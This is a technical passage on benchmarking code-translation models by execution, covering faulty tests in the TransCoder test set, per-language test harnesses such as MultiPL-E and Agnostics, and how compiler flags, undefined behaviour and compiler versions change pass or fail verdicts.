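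These differences cause a substantial share of failures in some translation directions. Yang and colleagues examined a sample of failed translations by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. In about 15 of the 52 failures from C++ to Python, the translated code returned a number with the wrong precision, for instance because the model had written "/" where it needed "//".

Rabbi and colleagues class differences in remainders and rounding as translation errors rather than faults in the test. That makes sense if the translation has to behave like the source program. But a translation that uses a plain "%" passes if the evaluator compares it with a Python reference that does the same.

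### What the TransCoder test set leaves out

A test set can also mislead if it contains only easy code. TransCoder's test set contained only standalone functions, which can run without first creating an object (a bundle of data and the functions that work on it). About half of the C++ and Python functions in the training data were standalone, but only 15% of the Java functions were.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read through the Java test set and found that none of its 868 examples defined a class, a template for creating objects. The word "class" didn't appear in the test or validation sets for any of the three languages. Some functions called themselves, but Davis saw none that called another function from the same program. The Python examples averaged about 11 lines.

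Of the first 100 Java examples, 45 used only features that students would normally learn in the first month or so of a programming course. Java and C++ handle many of these features in almost the same way. In one example, a function that adds up the diagonals of a grid, six consecutive lines are identical in the two languages. This similarity probably helps explain why TransCoder scored 80.9% when translating from Java to C++, far higher than in any other direction.

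Short functions also make a high score easier to reach, because CA gives no credit for code that is nearly right. A model that got each line right 99% of the time, independently, would translate about 90% of 11-line functions correctly, but only 37% of 100-line functions. Davis concluded that the evaluation did not show how well TransCoder handled the missing features, and thought it "a very safe bet" that the model would do worse on more sophisticated code.

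### Faulty tests

Davis was concerned with the range of the examples. Three later groups checked whether the tests were correct, and all three repaired the set.

Tang and colleagues looked at translation from C++ to Python and found that more than a quarter of the examples were faulty:

| Fault | Programs affected |
|---|---|
| Wrong Python reference | over 100 |
| Exact comparison of numbers that can differ slightly | over 40 |
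| Exact comparison of placeholder values | about 12 |
| Inputs that make no sense for the function | 7 |
| Wrong or non-standard C++ source | about 5 |

In more than 60 programs, the Python reference used "/" where it needed "//" to match the C++ code. A correct candidate therefore fails whenever the division leaves a fraction, while a candidate with the same mistake passes. TransCoder made this mistake in the averaging function.

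The placeholder values come from functions that look for a minimum. In C++, these often start from the largest value an integer can hold, 2,147,483,647, and return it if they find nothing smaller. Python integers have no largest value, so each translation needs a substitute, such as infinity. Tang and colleagues changed the comparison to treat any two outputs above 100 million as equal.

It isn't always clear whether an input makes sense. Some functions take a number written as text, and C++ code often converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". This gives the right digit for "7" and a meaningless but valid number for "a". Python's `int` also converts "7" correctly, but it stops with an error on "a". Tang and colleagues treated letters in such tests as a fault and replaced them with digits. A paper by He and colleagues presents a translation that uses `int`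 as an example of a model's mistake, because it fails on characters that aren't digits. If the function is only meant to receive digits, treating the letters as a fault in the test seems more reasonable.

Yang and colleagues covered all three languages. Four of the researchers checked the 568 functions that had a test in at least one language, and two people reviewed each correction. They found 252 errors: 132 in Python, 62 in C++ and 58 in Java. If each Python error affected a different function, about 23% of the Python functions had one, which is close to the figure Tang and colleagues reported.

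He and colleagues concentrated on tests that reject correct code because of its form. One example is a function that checks whether a number is divisible by 7 by repeatedly removing the last digit, doubling it and subtracting the result from what remains. For 371, it calculates 37 − 2 = 35, then 3 − 10 = −7. It drops the minus sign to get 7 and returns 1 for "yes". The Java reference uses the same method but returns `true`.

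A faithful Java translation of the C++ function also returns 1. The test script then compares 1 with `true`, which Java doesn't allow, so compilation fails and the candidate is marked wrong without being run on any input. The same comparison would have worked in C++ or Python, because both treat `true` as equal to 1. The self-check didn't reveal the problem because it only compared the Java reference with itself.

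He and colleagues changed the Java reference to return 1 and 0. That is right if the source program sets the standard, but a translation that returns `true` and `false`, as many Java programmers would write it, now fails to compile with the script in the same way.

The search script has a similar problem. It passes the array as the memory address of its first number, as is traditional in C++. A candidate that expects a vector, the resizable list in C++'s standard library, can't accept that address, so it doesn't compile even if its search is correct. He and colleagues added short wrapper functions that adapt the arguments, so the repaired script accepts both forms.

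Python candidates can fail because they accept too few arguments. In C++, functions like the search take the array's length as a separate argument because the array doesn't store it. A Python list stores its length, and GPT-3.5 sometimes left the argument out, as a Python programmer might. The test still supplies both arguments, so Python stops with an error. Adapting the script would not always be enough, because some tests deliberately use a length shorter than the array, like the search for 0 described earlier.

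He and colleagues also found a Python script that couldn't run because of a stray comma in its list of inputs. It can't have passed the self-check in that state, so someone probably introduced the error later, perhaps while editing the inputs by hand.

### How repairs changed the scores

Tang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on both the original and the repaired tests, translating from C++ to Python. They tried three prompts, which gave the model different amounts of information about the function's name and arguments:

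| What the prompt gave the model | CA on original tests | CA on repaired tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the word that begins a Python function | 80.8% | 90.0% |
| The reference's name and arguments | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| The name and arguments with their types | 80.6% | 90.8% |

The repairs raised CA by 7 to 10 percentage points, eliminating 37% to 53% of the model's apparent failures. Faults of this size matter more as models improve, because real mistakes become rarer while the faulty tests still reject the same correct answers.

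Not every faulty test causes a false failure. If more than 25% of the tests were faulty and GPT-3.5 still passed about 81% of them all, then at least 6% of all the tests must have been faulty ones that it passed. Some faults only affect candidates written in a particular way, while others let wrong code pass.

The repairs may also have added some false passes. Tang and colleagues replaced exact comparison with the 0.1% formula in more than 40 programs, including some that return integers. For whole numbers above about 1,000, that formula accepts a result that is off by one. The true effect of the faults could therefore be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

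Faulty tests can also favour one translation method over another. OpenAI's Codex scored 80.4% on the original set, and 92.5% with Self-debug, a method that lets a model revise its code after seeing test results. Tang and colleagues argue that when a reference or test is wrong, this feedback can lead a model to replace a faithful translation with one that passes. They had no Self-debug results on the repaired tests, so they couldn't measure how much of the gain came from this.

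Another reason to distrust high scores is that GPT models had probably seen the test set during training. Given only a function's name and arguments, they could often reproduce the whole program from the test set, including its unusual spacing. Repairing the tests does not solve this problem.

The other two audits don't include a before-and-after comparison. Yang and colleagues re-ran TransCoder on their repaired set, where it scored 27.8% from Java to C++, compared with the 80.9% its developers reported. The repairs seem unlikely to explain such a large drop. A more plausible explanation is a difference in how the two teams ran the model or processed its output.

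Even the repaired versions give different results for the same model. GPT-3.5 averaged 86.0% across the six directions on Yang's version and 76.3% on the version by He and colleagues. The averages were almost the same for translation into Java (78.5% and 78.6%) but differed for Python (88.1% and 73.3%) and C++ (91.2% and 77.0%). The two teams used different prompts as well as different repairs, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. But it is larger than the gain many papers report for a new translation method, so CA scores on the "TransCoder test set" are comparable only if they come from the same version and setup.

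## Building a harness for each programming language

Even the repaired TransCoder scripts cover only C++, Java and Python. To judge functions in Rust or R, an evaluator needs a new harness, which is the code that inserts a candidate function, builds it, feeds it inputs, compares the outputs and records the result. In 2020, Ren and colleagues objected that CA must be designed anew for each programming language. Researchers have since automated most of this work for short, self-contained code, but much less of it for code that depends on other software.

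### The parts that depend on the language

Almost every part of a harness changes with the language:

| Part of the harness | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting the candidate | The code that must surround a function | Java needs a class around it, and a PHP file needs an opening tag |
| Writing test values | The notation for lists, dictionaries and missing values | Python's `None` is `null` in PHP |
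| Declaring types | Whether the code must state the type of each argument and result | Rust and Go require this, but Ruby doesn't |
| Testing equality | Whether "==" compares contents or locations in memory | Two separate lists of the same numbers are equal in Python but not in JavaScript |
| Building and running | The commands, and whether there is a separate build step | C++ needs a compiler, while Lua can run directly |
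| Classifying the result | When and how a mistake shows up | A misspelled variable name stops a C++ build, but Python crashes only on reaching that line |

Storing the expected outputs with the test removes the need for a reference function in every language, but someone still has to write those outputs in each language's notation.

### Translating tests but not functions

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) automated this step for 18 languages in *MultiPL-E*, starting from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. For each target language, they wrote a small program that translates a problem's description, its tests, and the function's signature (the line that gives its name and arguments). The model being tested writes the function's body, so the program has to translate values such as `[1, 2, 3]` but not loops or calculations.

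This keeps the translators short, at about 130 lines on average, ranging from 38 for Racket to 479 for Swift. Languages that check types before running the code need longer translators, averaging 196 lines, compared with 68 for the rest. Each language also needs a script of about 20 lines that compiles the candidate if necessary, runs it and classifies the result. In total, fewer than 2,400 lines of translator code turned 562 Python problems into about 10,000 problems in other languages. HumanEval-X, a similar benchmark, relied on hand translation of the HumanEval problems and covered only four new languages.

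An invented example shows why types add work. Suppose a Python function called `longest` takes a list of lists and returns the longest one, or `None` if the outer list is empty. Its signature and one of its tests are:

```
def longest(rows: List[List[int]]) -> Optional[List[int]]:

assert longest([[1], [2, 3]]) == [2, 3]
```

`Optional[List[int]]` means that the result is either a list of integers or `None`. Under MultiPL-E's rules, the Rust version looks like this:

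```
fn longest(rows: Vec<Vec<isize>>) -> Option<Vec<isize>> {
    // the model writes this part
}

fn main() {
    assert_eq!(longest(vec![vec![1], vec![2, 3]]), Some(vec![2, 3]));
}
```

Python's list becomes a `Vec`, and its integer becomes an `isize`. The expected answer changes more. In Rust, a result that may be missing has to be either `None` or a value wrapped in `Some`, so `[2, 3]` becomes `Some(vec![2, 3])`. The same Python list appears inside the argument without the wrapper, because nothing there is optional. The translator can't tell which form to use from the value alone, so it follows the type and the value together:

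| Python type | Python value | Rust value |
|---|---|---|
| `int` | `2` | `2` |
| `List[T]` | `[a, b]` | `vec![a, b]`, after translating `a` and `b` as type `T` |
| `Optional[T]` | `None` | `None` |
| `Optional[T]` | any other value `v` | `Some(v)`, after translating `v` as type `T` |

To convert the expected answer, the translator applies the last rule, then the list rule, then the integer rule twice. If it left out `Some`, the comparison would not compile in Rust, and every candidate would fail, including the correct ones. Because conversion depends on types in this way, stating them in the prompt helped the language models that Rabbi and colleagues used to convert tests.

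HumanEval has type annotations for most functions, and Cassano and colleagues added the rest. MBPP has none, so they inferred the types from the values in the tests.

The test also has to compare lists by their contents, a check programmers call deep equality. Rust's `assert_eq!` does this, as does `==` in Python. In JavaScript, `==` checks whether two lists are the same object in memory, so it would reject a correct `[2, 3]`. MultiPL-E therefore imports a deep comparison from a JavaScript testing library.

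The harness also has to detect where the candidate ends. Early code models often kept writing after they had finished the function. For example, when InCoder was given only the signature of a function for the mean, it also wrote functions for the variance and the standard deviation. MultiPL-E cuts the text at a marker that depends on the language, such as a closing brace at the start of a line in C++. Newer chat models usually put their code in a marked block, which is easier to extract.

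### How the translator affects the score

The translator generates the prompt as well as the tests, so its design can change a model's score. Perl functions receive their arguments in one array without individual names, and MultiPL-E adds lines that name them. Without those lines, OpenAI Codex's pass rate in Perl fell by 8 percentage points. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments raised its pass rate by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 points in PHP. A gap of a few points between two languages may therefore come from the harness rather than the model.

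The choice of types can also affect correctness. Python stores decimal numbers in 64 bits. MultiPL-E uses a 64-bit type for them in Rust, but in C++ and Java it uses `float`, a 32-bit type with about seven significant digits. A correct C++ function might therefore return a slightly different number from Python's.

Mistakes in a translated harness can be hard to notice. MultiPL-E has no reference functions in the target languages, so the TransCoder team's self-check isn't possible. If a translator produces a test that can't compile, the model scores zero on that problem, as it would if it couldn't write the language.

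Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) extended MultiPL-E to OCaml in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, and their printed example contains a mistake of this type. It gives the argument's type as Python's `str` instead of OCaml's `string`. This is probably only a slip in the figure, since models did solve OCaml problems with the extended system, but in a real prompt it would have stopped every candidate from compiling.

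### What MultiPL-E left out

MultiPL-E excludes three of HumanEval's 164 problems because their prompts contain extra Python functions, which the translators can't handle. For typed languages, it excludes up to five more that use types such as `Any`, which accepts every kind of value and has no equivalent in many of these languages. In the worst case, about 95% of the problems remain. Two other problems used random tests, which Cassano and colleagues replaced with fixed ones.

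That share is high partly because HumanEval is simple. Its functions take and return plain data such as numbers, strings and lists, and nearly all its tests compare one output with one expected value. MultiPL-E can't translate a test that passes a function as an argument. Very large numbers would also cause problems. For example, a Rust test containing the factorial of 21 would not compile, because the number is too large for `isize`.

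Cassano and colleagues also left out two whole languages, C and SQL, because Python's data types have no natural counterparts in them. C has no standard dictionary or resizable list, and SQL, the main database query language, works with tables. Bash, the command language of many Linux systems, was a borderline case. Bash programs usually represent a list as text with spaces between the elements, and MultiPL-E does the same, so a list containing the single string "a b" looks the same as a list containing "a" and "b".

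### Sharing the code that runs the tests

Much of a harness does not depend on the problem being tested, so several benchmarks can share it. *XCODEEVAL* (Khan, Bari and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExecEval, a service that runs programs in 11 languages. The user sends it a program, the name of the language, and a list of inputs with their expected outputs, all as text. For example, a Python program that adds two numbers might come with the input "1 1" and the expected output "2". To test a Go version, the user changes the program and the language name but keeps the tests.

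For each test, ExecEval returns one of six results: compilation error, runtime error, memory limit exceeded, time limit exceeded, wrong answer or passed. A short entry for each language contains the commands for building and running a program. The JavaScript entry includes a command that checks the syntax without running the program, so ExecEval can report a JavaScript syntax error as a compilation error. Lachaux and colleagues, by contrast, counted Python syntax errors as runtime failures. So error categories from different harnesses may not be comparable, even when the pass rates are.

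*FullStack Bench* (2024), a paper from ByteDance, introduced SandboxFusion, which runs code in 23 languages. These include Verilog, which is used to design computer chips, and Lean, which is used to write mathematical proofs. SandboxFusion accepts tests as text, as ExecEval does, or as scripts in the same language as the generated code. When the test is a script, SandboxFusion extracts the code from the model's answer, combines it with the script, and runs the result. Combining them requires language-specific code. In Java, for instance, SandboxFusion may have to put classes into separate files.

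*Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more modular design. Each of its eight languages has its own container, an isolated environment with its own software, and users can add containers for other languages.

Evaluators who use these services don't have to write the code that builds and runs programs, but they still have to write tests. The ByteDance team needed problems and tests in 16 languages for its own benchmark. Language models helped draft them, and programmers wrote some of the problems and reviewed the results.

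### Calling every language from Python

Another option is to write each test once in Python and have Python call the candidate directly. *SUT* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does this with existing libraries, JPype for Java and pybind11 for C++. One of its tests requires a translated C++ function to divide 9 by 2, 3 and 4 and return 4, 3 and 2. The expected answers are ordinary Python values, so the test needs no reference function in the target language.

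Qi and colleagues used the method for hand-written tests of basic language features, such as a particular type of loop. GPT-3.5 passed an average of 66.4% of these, compared with 92.6% of TransCoder's tests after the researchers removed faulty ones. They attribute such failures partly to source-language features that the target language lacks.

The method covers only four languages (C++, Java, Python and C#), and adding another requires a suitable library. Converting data between languages can also hide what a function does. By default, pybind11 copies a Python list into a new C++ list. If a candidate function sorts the copy, the original keeps its old order, so a test that checks the original would reject a correct sorting function.

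### Text in, text out

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) avoids converting values by testing whole programs instead of functions. Each program reads and prints text, as in most programming contests, so the same verifier, the program that checks the output, can be used for every language.

They first had a language model rewrite existing Python problems in this form. In one MBPP problem, the task is to write a function `is_not_prime`, with the test `is_not_prime(10) == True`. In the new version, the task is to write a program that reads a whole number and prints "True" or "False", and the test is the input "10" with the expected output "True".

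A new language then needs only a short configuration file. Apart from the instructions for the model, the one for Fortran has four lines. These four lines give the command that installs a Fortran compiler, a name for the file that will hold the candidate, and the commands for compiling that file and running the resulting program.

The verifier saves the candidate under the given filename, compiles it, runs it on each input and compares what it prints with the expected output. Adding OCaml and Fortran took the researchers about an hour each. They estimate that a MultiPL-E translator needs about 500 lines of code, although in the 2022 version only the Swift translator was close to that length.

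The purpose of the system was to train models in less common languages by rewarding them for programs that passed. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, for each language. They then tested the copies on contest problems in the text format and, where possible, on MultiPL-E's function problems:

| Language | Contest problems, before and after training | MultiPL-E, before and after training |
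|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% → 23% | 61% → 64% |
| Julia | 10% → 22% | 51% → 54% |
| R | 10% → 15% | 36% → 43% |
| OCaml | 1% → 7% | not tested |
| Fortran | 0% → 15% | not tested |

The gains on MultiPL-E suggest that the models learned more than how to read and print text. But scores on the two types of test don't always rise together. When the researchers trained the Lua model on the rewritten MBPP problems instead of contest problems, its score on the contest problems rose from 11% to 15%, while its MultiPL-E score fell from 61% to 51%.

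A score near zero could also mean that the harness is broken. The researchers therefore included five very easy problems, such as adding two numbers, in their held-out test set to show whether a model could solve anything in a given language.

### What the text format loses

Many problems don't fit the format. The language model converted 776 of MBPP's 974 problems, or about 80%. The researchers used 499 of LiveCodeBench's 880 problems and left out the 381 that came with Python starter code. They also excluded contest problems with more than one correct answer, because the shared verifier accepts only one output.

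More seriously for CA, the test no longer checks the function's interface. A translated function usually has to fit into a larger program, which calls it with arguments of particular types and needs a particular type back. Printed text doesn't show whether a function returned the number 3 or the string "3". It also doesn't show whether the function changed its arguments, unless the program prints them afterwards.

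Some data is ambiguous when written as text. The instructions for rewriting MBPP put each row of a nested list on its own line and separate two nested lists with a blank line. An empty row also prints as a blank line, so if a function takes two nested lists, an empty row looks the same as the gap between them.

The format also adds work unrelated to the algorithm. In the prime-number problem, the program must print "True" with a capital T. Python does this by default, but Lua and Julia print "true" and R prints "TRUE", so programs in those languages need extra code to pass. Reading the input can also be difficult. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues mention that R has several ways to read text, only one of which works reliably across setups, and they had to explain this in the prompt. A model can therefore fail a text-based test even though it would have written the function correctly.

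### Which languages remain uncovered

Of the benchmarks listed in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, McEval (2024) covers the most programming languages, with 40. Several newer benchmarks cover fewer languages but use different kinds of tasks.

*Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) introduced HumanEval-X++, which tests translation into 25 languages. It required no new translators because it reuses MultiPL-E's, which now cover more than the original 18 languages. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extended LiveCodeBench from Python to 12 languages. It keeps the original data format, so it can include new problems as LiveCodeBench adds them.

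Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, instead created separate problems for each of 20 languages. A language model wrote a solution and a set of test inputs, and the researchers ran the solution to get the expected outputs. The model then wrote a problem description to match. This takes very little human work, but if the solution is wrong, the expected outputs can be wrong too. A second model reviewed the problems and tests to catch such mistakes.

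Using different problems for each language also makes scores hard to compare across languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems but 40.3% of the Python ones, although Python is far more common in training data. One likely reason is that Chou and colleagues discarded any problem that a smaller model solved ten times out of ten. If that model was weak in Elixir, more of the easy Elixir problems would have remained. MultiPL-E avoids this by using the same problems in every language.

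| Benchmark | Languages | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| McEval (2024) | 40 | Short pieces of code |
| HumanEval-X++ (2026) | 25 | Translations of short functions |
| AutoCodeBench (2025) | 20 | Self-contained solutions to harder problems |
| Multi-LCB (2026) | 12 | Solutions to contest problems |
| PolyCodeEval (2026) | 5 | Parts of real software projects |

Benchmarks drawn from real projects cover far fewer languages. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) takes its tasks from 58 open-source projects, each of which has to build and run in full, and covers only Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++.

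Even 40 languages is a small share of those in use. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues note that The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, contains 619 languages. But ten of them make up over 90% of the collection, so existing benchmarks probably cover most public code.

Older business languages are a clearer gap. COBOL and MUMPS, a language used in medical software, are both missing from the published language lists of MultiPL-E, ExecEval, SandboxFusion and AutoCodeBench. One reason, according to *Agnostics*, is that experts in rarer languages are hard to find. The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) identifies old systems and specialised libraries as the main remaining gap between academic tests and industrial software.

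Running a language is often easier than reproducing the systems its programs depend on. ExecEval runs C and FullStack Bench includes SQL, both of which MultiPL-E left out. COBOL has a free command-line compiler, so adding it to a text-based harness would probably take hours rather than months. But a bank's COBOL programs also depend on its databases, files and other programs, and a useful test would have to reproduce them. Qi and colleagues' main objection to CA is that a test environment for code with such complex dependencies is too expensive to build.

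The part of the 2020 objection about programming languages is therefore much weaker for short, self-contained code. Each language still needs its own harness, but building one takes an hour to perhaps a few days, and later benchmarks can reuse it. The objection still holds for code that relies on databases or specialised libraries, although the main effort there is reproducing the surrounding software, which can differ between projects even in the same language.

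## How the compiler and its settings change the verdict

Ren and colleagues also objected that CA has to be designed for specific compilers. Even with a working harness, the toolchain (the compiler or interpreter with its version, flags and linked libraries) can affect whether a candidate passes. A missing flag can stop a correct function from building, and a different version or optimisation setting can change what a function returns.

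### From source text to running program

A C function goes through several stages before it returns anything. This one calculates the length of the longest side of a right-angled triangle:

```
#include <math.h>

double longest_side(double a, double b) {
    return sqrt(a * a + b * b);
}
```

The compiler first parses the text, checking it against the grammar of the language, and stops if a bracket or semicolon is missing. It then checks types. If the candidate had declared `a` as a string, the multiplication would be invalid and the compiler would stop with an error. If the code passes both checks, the compiler converts the function into machine instructions.

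Those instructions are still incomplete. The file `math.h` only declares that `sqrt` takes a decimal number and returns one. The code that calculates the root is in a separate library, and a program called the linker has to find it and join it to the candidate. On Linux, the flag `-lm` makes the linker search the maths library. Linuxtopia, a site that hosts Linux guides, shows the full command for a small square-root program, `gcc -Wall calc.c -lm -o calc`. Without `-lm`, a program that needs the library's `sqrt` fails at the linking stage, even if its code is correct. The flag should come after the file that needs it because the linker handles files and libraries in order, according to *Options for Linking*, part of the manual for GCC, a widely used free compiler.

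A program that links can still fail to start, for instance if it needs a library that is on the build machine but not on the test machine. The program must compile, link and start before the harness gives it the first input.

Python has fewer stages. The interpreter parses the whole file, then executes it line by line without type-checking it first. It looks for a library only when it reaches the line that imports it.

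### Where TransCoder's translations failed

The TransCoder team recorded how each translation failed (all figures are percentages of the functions tested):

| Direction | Passed | Compilation error | Runtime error | Wrong output | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 60.9 | 27.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| C++ to Python | 44.5 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 18.1 | 0.9 |
| Java to C++ | 80.9 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
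| Java to Python | 35.0 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| Python to C++ | 32.2 | 29.0 | 4.9 | 32.6 | 1.3 |
| Python to Java | 24.7 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

When TransCoder translated C++ to Java, about 70% of failures were compilation errors. From C++ to Python there were none, but 36.5% of the translations failed with a runtime error. The team counted Python syntax errors as runtime errors, so the lack of compilation errors doesn't mean that TransCoder wrote better-formed Python. In one Python translation, it kept the C++ expression `h--`, which lowers `h` by one. Python has no such operator, so the interpreter rejects the file before running any of it, much as a Java compiler rejects a file with a syntax error.

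Adding the two columns gives a fairer comparison. The combined rate is 11.4% from Java to C++ and between 31.6% and 36.5% in the other five directions. The large difference between Java and Python in the table therefore comes mostly from labelling.

Even the combined rates aren't fully comparable, because a compiler checks the whole function for mistakes such as a misspelled variable, while Python raises an error only when it runs that line. If the mistake is in a branch for empty arrays and none of the ten test arrays is empty, the Python version passes, but a Java version with the same mistake fails to compile.

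The team suggested restricting the model to code that compiles. That would eliminate compilation errors, but some of the affected translations would probably still fail in other ways. Among translations from Python to C++, more returned a wrong output than failed to compile.

### When the build command is at fault

A compilation or linking error can also be the evaluator's fault. Rabbi and colleagues looked for such cases in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, using five languages (C, C++, Go, Java and Python). They took 250 programs per translation direction from Avatar, 200 per direction from CodeNet (a large collection of contest solutions) and 164 functions from EvalPlus. This came to 6,164 translations, which they ran with the models GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder.

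GPT-4o failed on about 600 of them, and the researchers inspected 150 of those failures by hand. They examined the compiler's messages, then the error traces and test outputs, and finally the evaluation setup, without changing the translated code. They called a failure evaluation-induced if correcting the setup alone made the program compile and pass. When the cause was unclear, they changed one part of the setup at a time.

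The main build problem was missing linker flags. Evaluation scripts often use the same minimal command for every C program, such as `gcc file.c -o file`. Besides `-lm` for the maths library, the translations sometimes needed `-lgmp` for GMP, a library for very large integers, or `-lssl` and `-lcrypto` for encryption. The scripts recorded the resulting linker errors as translation failures. C++ programs are less likely to fail for lack of `-lm` because `g++` links the maths library automatically.

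A missing `-lgmp` flag can favour the worse of two translations. A C version of the factorial function needs something like GMP to match Python's answer for 21. A version that uses GMP doesn't build without the flag, but one that uses ordinary 64-bit integers does, and it passes if no test input is above 20.

It isn't clear that a harness should supply every library a model might choose, though. Adding the flag doesn't help if GMP isn't installed, and the model has no information about installed libraries unless the prompt lists them. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that evaluators check for missing dependencies during setup and report them separately from translation failures.

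Other build failures come from errors in the candidate program itself. Go's compiler rejects any program with an unused import or variable. Models often leave these in when translating from less strict languages, so a Go translation can fail to build even when its logic is correct. No change to the setup would fix this, so the failure isn't evaluation-induced. The same is true when a model imports a library that doesn't exist in the target language. For *TransLibEval* (2025), a benchmark for translating code that uses outside libraries, researchers spent 360 hours examining 4,831 failures by GPT-4o. They attributed 36.44% to invalid libraries, such as Python's numpy in Java code, 11.0% to missing libraries and 8.12% to missing import statements.

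The faulty Java tests that language models produced from EvalPlus also cause false failures, but Rabbi and colleagues list these as model-dependent rather than evaluation-induced, because the number of faulty tests varies with the model that converts them. They also list explanatory text mixed in with the code as model-dependent. It affected fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's outputs and about 5% of Magicoder's. The same group includes programs that define the right function but never call it, and so print nothing. A simple script can find and add the missing call, but an evaluator has to decide whether a model should get credit for code that needed correcting.

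The study shows that false failures of this kind exist, but Rabbi and colleagues don't report what share of all failures were false or how many were caused by missing flags. Three people inspected separate parts of the sample, so we can't tell how often two of them would have agreed. GPT-4o failed on about 600 of 6,164 translations, so removing every false failure could raise its overall score by at most about 10 percentage points. The effect on translations into C alone could be larger, because missing linker flags matter most there.

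### When two valid builds give different answers

A missing flag produces an error message, but other settings change a function's output without warning. The best-known cause in C and C++ is undefined behaviour, which covers operations for which the language standard sets no requirements, so any result is allowed. One example is signed overflow, or overflow in an integer type that can hold negative numbers. Java requires the result to wrap around, so adding 1 to the largest integer gives the lowest one.

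Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, explains the consequences with a function like this:

```
int next_is_larger(int a) {
    return (a + 1) > a;
}
```

The function returns 1, meaning "true", for every value except the largest, for which the standard allows anything. An optimizing compiler can therefore skip the addition and always return 1. GCC's `-fwrapv` flag makes integers wrap around as they do in Java, so with it the function has to return 0 for the largest value.

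Changing the optimisation level can have the same effect. A programmer posted an example to GCC's mailing list (2017), lightly rewritten here:

```
int small = 0;
for (int n = INT_MAX - 5; n <= INT_MAX - 2; n += 3)
    if (n <= 1) small = 1;
printf("%d", small);
```

The program printed 1 without optimisation (`-O0`) and 0 with it (`-O2`), with otherwise identical build commands. The second time the loop adds 3, the result exceeds `INT_MAX`, the largest value an `int` can hold. If it wraps around to a negative number, `n` is below 1 and `small` becomes 1. But an optimising compiler is allowed to ignore the possibility of overflow. In that case `n` starts large and only increases, so the check can never succeed and the compiler can remove it.

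CA's test script builds the reference and the candidate together with the same settings, but this doesn't guarantee that both handle overflow the same way. In *Understanding Integer Overflow in C/C++*, Dietz, Li and colleagues give an example where the same comparison has two answers within one build. Their program checks whether `INT_MAX + 1` is greater than `INT_MAX`, first directly and then by passing `INT_MAX` to a function like the one above. When compiled at `-O2` with GCC, LLVM or Intel's compiler, it printed 0 for the first check and 1 for the second. A reference and a candidate that do the same calculation in slightly different ways could therefore disagree, and the candidate would fail although neither answer is more correct than the other.

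This can only happen if a test input causes an overflow, as some of the random inputs in TransCoder's test set did. For example, the sequence function from the Hugging Face version overflows for input 33. Java defines the wrapped result, while a C++ version that returns an `int` has no defined result, though most builds would probably give the same number as Java.

Undefined overflow is also common in established software. Dietz and colleagues ran the test suites of 1,172 popular packages for Debian, a version of Linux, and found undefined overflows in 16% of the packages. They call these "time bombs", because the code may work until a newer compiler optimises it differently. In 2005, for example, a new version of GCC broke part of the database PostgreSQL this way, and the PostgreSQL developers added `-fwrapv` to their build.

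An evaluator can use the same flag, but candidates are then judged by behavior that standard C doesn't guarantee. Another option is to remove the inputs that cause overflow. Clang now includes a checker, built by Dietz and colleagues, that reports overflows when they occur, so compiling the reference with it would show which inputs to discard. The checks slowed a set of standard programs by 30% to 44% on average, which hardly matters for a short function and ten inputs.

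### Differences between processors

Some results vary even when the code contains no undefined behaviour, partly because the sizes of C's number types depend on the target processor. Dietz and colleagues give a function that checks whether −1, stored as a `long`, is greater than 1, stored as an `unsigned` integer. When GCC compiles it for 64-bit PC processors, the function correctly returns false. On 32-bit PC processors, the two types have the same size, so C's rules convert −1 to the unsigned number 4,294,967,295 before comparing, and the function returns true.

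Calculations with decimal numbers can give different results because some processors can multiply and add in a single instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a function calculates `x * y + z` for 0.1, 10 and −1. The computer stores 0.1 as a number very slightly above 0.1. With separate instructions, the product rounds to exactly 1, so the result is 0. The combined instruction doesn't round the product before adding, so the result is about 0.00000000000000006.

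TransCoder's comparison formula would accept either result, but an exact comparison would not accept both. The tolerance would not help if the function returned whether the result was greater than zero, because the two builds would then return different truth values.

GCC uses the combined instruction by default where the processor supports it. In the blog post *-ffp-contract=fast*, kristerw (2021) notes that whether GCC uses it can depend on the optimisation level, and even on unrelated changes elsewhere in the code. The flag `-ffp-contract=off` stops GCC from using it and makes the results consistent on 64-bit PC processors.

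### What changes with a new version

A compiler update can change the verdict on code that nobody has touched. The last three major versions of GCC each rejected some code that the previous version had accepted by default:

| Code in the candidate | Last version to accept it | First version to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| C code that calls `strlen` without including `string.h` | GCC 13, with a warning | GCC 14 |
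| C code that defines its own type called `bool` | GCC 14 | GCC 15 |
| C++ code with a variable called `concept` or `requires` | GCC 15 | GCC 16 |
| C++ code that reads input text into a `char*` | GCC 15 | GCC 16 |

With the first change, GCC stopped accepting features that C had dropped in 1999 or earlier. It had kept accepting them for the sake of old programs, according to GCC's guide to version 14. A candidate that fails for this reason was never valid modern C. The other changes came from new default standards. GCC 15 moved from the 2017 version of C to the 2023 version, in which `bool` is a reserved word, and GCC 16 moved to the 2020 standard for C++. A candidate that fails because of these changes is correct under the older standard, so the failure is hard to blame on the model unless the prompt named the standard. Stating the standard in the build command, for example with `-std=gnu17`,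 avoids the problem.

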